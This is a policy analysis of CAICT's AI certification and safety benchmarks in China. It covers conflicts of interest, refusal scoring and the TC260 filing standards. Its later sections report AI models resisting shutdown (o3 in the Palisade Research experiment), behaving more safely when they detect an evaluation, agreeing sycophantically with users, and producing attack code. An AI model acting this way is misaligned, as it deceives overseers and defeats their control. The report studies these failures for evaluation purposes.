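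Sheehan thought CAICT's certification could speed up research on making algorithms understandable if the testing was rigorous. Otherwise it could become "bureaucratic rent seeking", in which an official body gains money or influence by controlling something companies need while adding little value. For example, a city government might require a certificate from every company bidding to supply its cameras. Companies would then pay for the test however easy it was, and the city's cameras would be no better. Sheehan described this as a risk and gave no evidence that it had happened. Knowing how many products failed, and why, would help outsiders judge which outcome had occurred.

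### Can CAICT judge the industry it serves?

The worry about rent seeking is greater because CAICT helps write the standards, runs the tests and belongs to the ministry that promotes the industry. It could favour companies without falsifying results. If a drafting committee sets the pass mark at a level its members' products already reach, the laboratory can test every product honestly and still pass nearly all of them.

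CAICT's ties to this industry also predated its AI programme. In 2015, the year before Liu became president, the payments company Ant founded an alliance with CAICT, Alibaba, Huawei and others for verifying people's identity online. According to Zhang Wu's slides, the alliance spread face and fingerprint login, and more than 1.6 billion devices had connected to its technical platform. CAICT thus helped to promote a technology that it later assessed. JD, CAICT's partner on the white paper, is a large technology company with its own interest in what counts as trustworthy. A buyer could reasonably want evidence beyond CAICT's word, although none of this shows that CAICT favoured anyone.

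The best argument against separating these jobs completely is that it would make the tests worse. Few people understand both how a facial recognition system fails and how to write a requirement that a laboratory can check, and many of them work for the companies. A tester who never speaks to developers may miss the newest attacks. CAICT also has a reason to be strict, because its certificates would lose value if certified products kept failing in public.

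A testing body inside a ministry that promotes industry can produce results that don't suit its own country's companies, as NIST did in 2018. NIST contributes to technical standards as well as testing facial recognition, and it belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which promotes American business. Chinese developers still took the top five places in its 2018 ranking, the results of which TechNode described as an official guide for American government purchases.

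The NIST precedent supports CAICT's structure more than its practice, because NIST publishes its results and competitors can study them. CAICT could get much of the same benefit by publishing its pass marks, error rates and numbers of failures, and by letting a second laboratory repeat some of the tests. Under FIDO, an industry group sets the requirements and an accredited laboratory does the testing. Companies can still influence the requirements, but a laboratory that did not write them has less reason to hide flaws in them. The harder change for CAICT would be to stop selling advice to companies whose products it tests, since it advertises the two services together.

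## Large models, binding rules and what the certificates are worth, 2023 to 2026

Face-login software does one job, but a large AI model can answer medical questions, write code and describe photographs, and it may do one of these safely and another badly. CAICT extended its assessments to such models after Liu Duo had left, mostly under Yu Xiaohui. There is no known statement by Liu on AI governance since she left CAICT, though she may well have made some as a vice mayor of Shanghai. She has no known new post since losing that office in September 2025.

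### Ratings for capability

CAICT's assessments covered both usefulness and safety from early on. *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a late-2024 survey of Chinese bodies that resemble the American and British AI safety institutes, divides the 2021 trustworthy AI evaluations into three parts. Two seem to have measured mainly usefulness, such as the quality of machine translation. The third covered risk, much of it about content governance. CAICT's AI laboratory counted 107 products and services from more than 60 companies in its tests that year, but the total does not separate the two kinds of test.

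In January 2025 CAICT opened an evaluation of multimodal models, which handle images, sound or video as well as text. Its testers apply the standard *Technical Requirements and Evaluation Methods for Multimodal Foundation Models*, which more than 60 organisations wrote together. The evaluation has four modules (core capabilities, comprehension, generation and specialised tests) and more than 30 indicators. The highest rating is Level 4+.

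In *A First in China*, an undated announcement that mentions a product launch in April 2025, SenseTime said its SenseNova model was the first in the country to reach Level 4+. The company highlights the model's ability to combine different kinds of material and convert one into another, its ease of use and its range of applications in industry. The announcement presents the rating as a foundation for "the trusted development of AI", but it gives no scores, does not explain what separates Level 4+ from the level below, and reports no results on misuse, privacy or false answers.

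The rating could help a company choose a model for analysing video, but it is poor evidence that the model is safe. A model's skill at interpreting photographs can also help someone work out where a stranger lives. CAICT wrote in January 2026 that, in its tests, multimodal models hallucinated (produced false or unfounded content) in more than 30 per cent of outputs, compared with more than 10 per cent for language models. It did not give SenseNova's rate.

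### Safety tests on Fangsheng

CAICT's main platform for testing large models is Fangsheng (方升), named after the earliest standardised measure in Chinese history. It is the third version of a platform CAICT launched in 2022 and covers capability, quality of service and safety. By March 2024 CAICT had evaluated more than 60 models from more than 30 organisations, including Huawei and Baidu.

The safety part began as a separate test, the AI Safety Benchmark, which CAICT developed with AIIA. According to the survey, it had 400,000 questions in Chinese, which covered text, images and video and were divided into three groups. The data group covered personal privacy and company secrets. The "bottom lines and red lines" group covered illegal and politically sensitive content. The ethics group included discrimination, mental health and "AI consciousness", which had two subcategories, "appeals for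 rights" and "anti-human inclinations".

These two subcategories come closest to a test for loss of control. CAICT may have had that danger in mind, since its 2024 report on Fangsheng cited the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton's concern about AI "taking over" humanity. But the survey could not establish what the questions measure. The Chinese words for "rights" and "power" sound the same, so "appeals for rights" could be a misprint for power-seeking, though this is less likely, according to the survey. On either reading, the tests seem to examine what a model writes, which may not show whether it would resist being switched off. A model that would resist might still answer every question politely, and a chatbot can write a demand for freedom because a user asked for one.

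In the first round, in early 2024, CAICT put 7,343 questions to eight models, including Alibaba's Qwen1.5 and Meta's Llama 2, and gave each model two scores. The responsibility score is the share of questions that the model answers accurately and appropriately. The safety score also counts refusals as successes. If a model answers 60 out of 100 questions well, refuses 35 and gives 5 bad answers, it scores 60 per cent for responsibility and 95 per cent for safety. A model that refused everything would get a perfect safety score, so a buyer needs both figures. CAICT published the scores without naming the model behind each result.

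The published results for 2025 were narrower, covering only hallucinations and the security of coding models, according to the social enterprise Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China. But the coding tests were among CAICT's most informative. CAICT tested 15 open-source models: nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated two as high risk, nine as medium, three as low and one as "controllable", according to Jeffrey Ding's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* in ChinAI.

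Another issue of AI Safety in China reports that, in tests that asked for code in plain language, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 per cent of attempts. At that rate, someone who made three independent attempts would have about a 70 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. When the testers asked the models to rewrite existing code for malicious purposes, the models resisted only 53.7 per cent of the time.

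CAICT published these results in November 2025, alongside a report in which it ranked risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. It gave loss of control a medium-low priority because the harm would be very severe but was unlikely in the near term. The ranking is a defensible guide to what companies should fix first, but a worse guide to what laboratories should study, because a good test for loss of control may take years to develop and would be needed before the danger is likely. CAICT partly allowed for this by recommending long-term monitoring and technical preparation.

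In February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of the benchmark, which also covers deception, loss of control, self-awareness and misuse in dangerous fields. The first results that year covered AI agents that carry out tasks for users on personal devices. Harmful content was rare, but many agents did not reliably refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests announced for the first half of 2026 covered only part of the new framework, and no CAICT result on loss of control is known to have been published since.

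### What the January 2026 report changed

CAICT presented its January 2026 report on AI safety governance as building on the 2021 white paper. The report keeps the older concerns with data protection, explanation, bias and traceability, and still relies on testing. Its main addition is a framework of "two horizontals and three verticals". The horizontals are management and technology, and the verticals are the development, deployment and use of a model. At each stage a company should have rules for its staff and technical protections.

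A developer would, for example, screen training data and hire people to attack the model before release. The company deploying the model would check the surrounding software and add guardrails, which are filters that block dangerous requests or answers. Whoever runs the final service would label AI-generated content and watch for users becoming emotionally dependent on the service. Splitting the work this way suits an industry in which a bank may build its customer service on another company's model. CAICT points out that such a bank often can't see the model's data or inner workings, so it can only add protections around the model, not fix its faults.

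CAICT also acknowledged that methods for identifying and testing AI risks were seriously inadequate. Hallucination and bias were hard to quantify in a standard way, and test results depended heavily on the setting and were hard to reproduce. Institutions had not agreed on methods, data or measures, so their results could not easily be compared. This is a serious admission because CAICT issues certificates, and a certificate is useful largely because a second competent laboratory would reach the same result.

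The report also cites research in which some models acted more safely when they recognised an evaluation, and an experiment by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model resisted being shut down in 7 of 100 runs. The shutdown experiment is a better test of control than asking whether a chatbot wants rights, because it examined what a model did. CAICT lists possible remedies, including disguising tests as ordinary work and monitoring a model's written reasoning, but its examples come from foreign organisations such as Anthropic, Apollo Research and OpenAI, and it reports no results of its own from these methods.

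The industry's voluntary pledges also lacked outside checks. By January 2026, 22 companies had signed AIIA's safety commitments, and 18 had disclosed a total of 43 examples of how they carried them out. CAICT had promised testing for these commitments in July 2025, but it was still only a proposal.

### The standard behind the filing process

CAICT's ratings are voluntary, but the generative AI rules of August 2023 require a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people to complete a security assessment and file with the CAC. In practice this covers most chatbots offered to the Chinese public.

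TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, gave companies and officials a way to carry out that assessment. Its *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, published on 29 February 2024, lists 31 risks, including politically forbidden content, discrimination and privacy violations. The developer needs a bank of at least 2,000 questions that covers all of them. Testers draw at least 1,000 at random, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers must be acceptable.

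Two further tests, with 300 questions each, deal with refusals. The model has to refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. The questions it should answer include ordinary ones about China's history and political system, so a developer can't pass by making the model avoid these subjects altogether.

The developer can do the assessment itself or hire an outside body, and it submits the results with its filing. A national standard based on the document, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025, though some of its figures may differ from those of 2024. The standard is voluntary, as the "T" indicates, but companies have a strong reason to follow it because officials use the requirements to judge filings.

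| Scheme | What it mainly tests | Does a company need it? | What the public learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAICT's multimodal evaluation | Capability | No | Ratings that companies announce |
| CAICT's AI Safety Benchmark | Harmful content, false answers and security | No | Totals and mostly anonymous scores |
| TC260's requirements | Content, training data and refusals | In practice, to file a public chatbot | Which services have completed filing |

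The filing process covers far more of the market than voluntary evaluations do. Shanghai's science and technology commission (STCSM) counted 137 large models that had passed filing in the city, apparently by the end of 2025. China's wider algorithm registry listed 3,739 generative AI tools by mid-2025, according to ChinAI's *Abandoned?*. That total is not directly comparable with the 60 models CAICT evaluated, because the registry lists tools rather than models.

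A standard backed by a regulator can still cover a narrow range of risks. The survey found that an early draft of TC260's requirements mentioned long-term risks such as AI deception and biological weapons, but the first draft of the national standard did not. The committee instead covered loss of control in a voluntary document, its AI Safety Governance Framework. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about loss of control in the framework's second version, from September 2025, and a third version followed a year later. According to ChinAI's summary of his views, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan said Chinese rules did not require regular red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) of the most advanced models and relied mainly on researchers' ethics and on timely reports to the government.

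Standards therefore gained most of their force from the regulator, but testing experience may still shape what the regulator asks for. In March 2026 TC260 set up a working group on AI safety with Wei Kai of CAICT as one of its vice-chairs, and in May the group discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). If CAICT's methods for testing agents or loss of control enter those standards, and the CAC then uses them in filing, those methods will no longer be optional for companies.

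MIIT is also expanding its own role. Chen (2026) reports in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that by July 2026 Chinese authorities had begun work on a state-led benchmark for risks such as data leaks and hallucinations.

### Have the certificates changed anything?

The best evidence would be a case in which a product failed a test, the company fixed it, and a second test confirmed the improvement. No such case is publicly known. To its credit, CAICT does publish bad results, but usually in a form that puts little pressure on any one company.

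In its test of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong, for example, the average rate across 26 models was 9.4 per cent and the highest was 25.5 per cent, according to TMTPost's *AI Safety Benchmark大模型迎合谄媚风险测试2026 Q3版结果发布* (2026). Eleven models were below 5 per cent, 14 were above 10 per cent and one was in between. The published summary does not name the models in the group below 5 per cent, so customers cannot use it to choose one of them.

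Anonymity also makes progress hard to follow. CAICT updates its benchmark every quarter, but the subject changes from hallucination to coding to sycophancy, and an outsider can't match one round's anonymous models with the next. CAICT has reported that one Chinese reasoning model's rate of harmful output under attack rose by 200 per cent. Ding's account does not give the starting rate, and a rise from 1 to 3 per cent would be a much smaller problem than a rise from 20 to 60 per cent.

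There is no known case of CAICT withdrawing an AI certificate. This could mean that certified products still meet the standard, that nobody has rechecked them, or that CAICT withdraws certificates without announcing it. The first explanation is hard to accept without evidence, because models change often.

No independent laboratory appears to have repeated a CAICT assessment on the same version of a model. The closest outside work covers different models or measures different things. In July 2026 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested GLM-5.2, from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), and found its safeguards and security "mixed", according to its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The 15 coding models CAICT assessed included four earlier GLM models, so the American result neither confirms nor contradicts CAICT's ratings. In May 2026 Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* reported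 from its own monitoring that protections against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. These findings do not show whether certified models do better than others.

The certificates' clearest effect is on publicity. Several experts told the survey's researchers that companies took part in CAICT's evaluations largely to show customers the quality of their products. In November 2026 the security company Shumei advertised an "excellent" certificate from CAICT for a product that filters what AI models receive and produce. CAICT had tested six functions, including blocking attacks, labelling AI-generated content and passing difficult cases to a person. The promotional article, on the news site 中华网, gives no detection rate or number of false alarms.

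Shumei also claimed that the result showed its product had reached a "national-level standard" (国家级标准), and suggested that companies buying such filters consider it. The phrase makes a voluntary assessment sound like compliance with a standard issued by the state. No known tender requires one of CAICT's large-model certificates, but some may exist, because Chinese tender documents are scattered across many local websites. A purchasing officer who accepted Shumei's description could also treat the certificate almost as a requirement without writing it into a tender.
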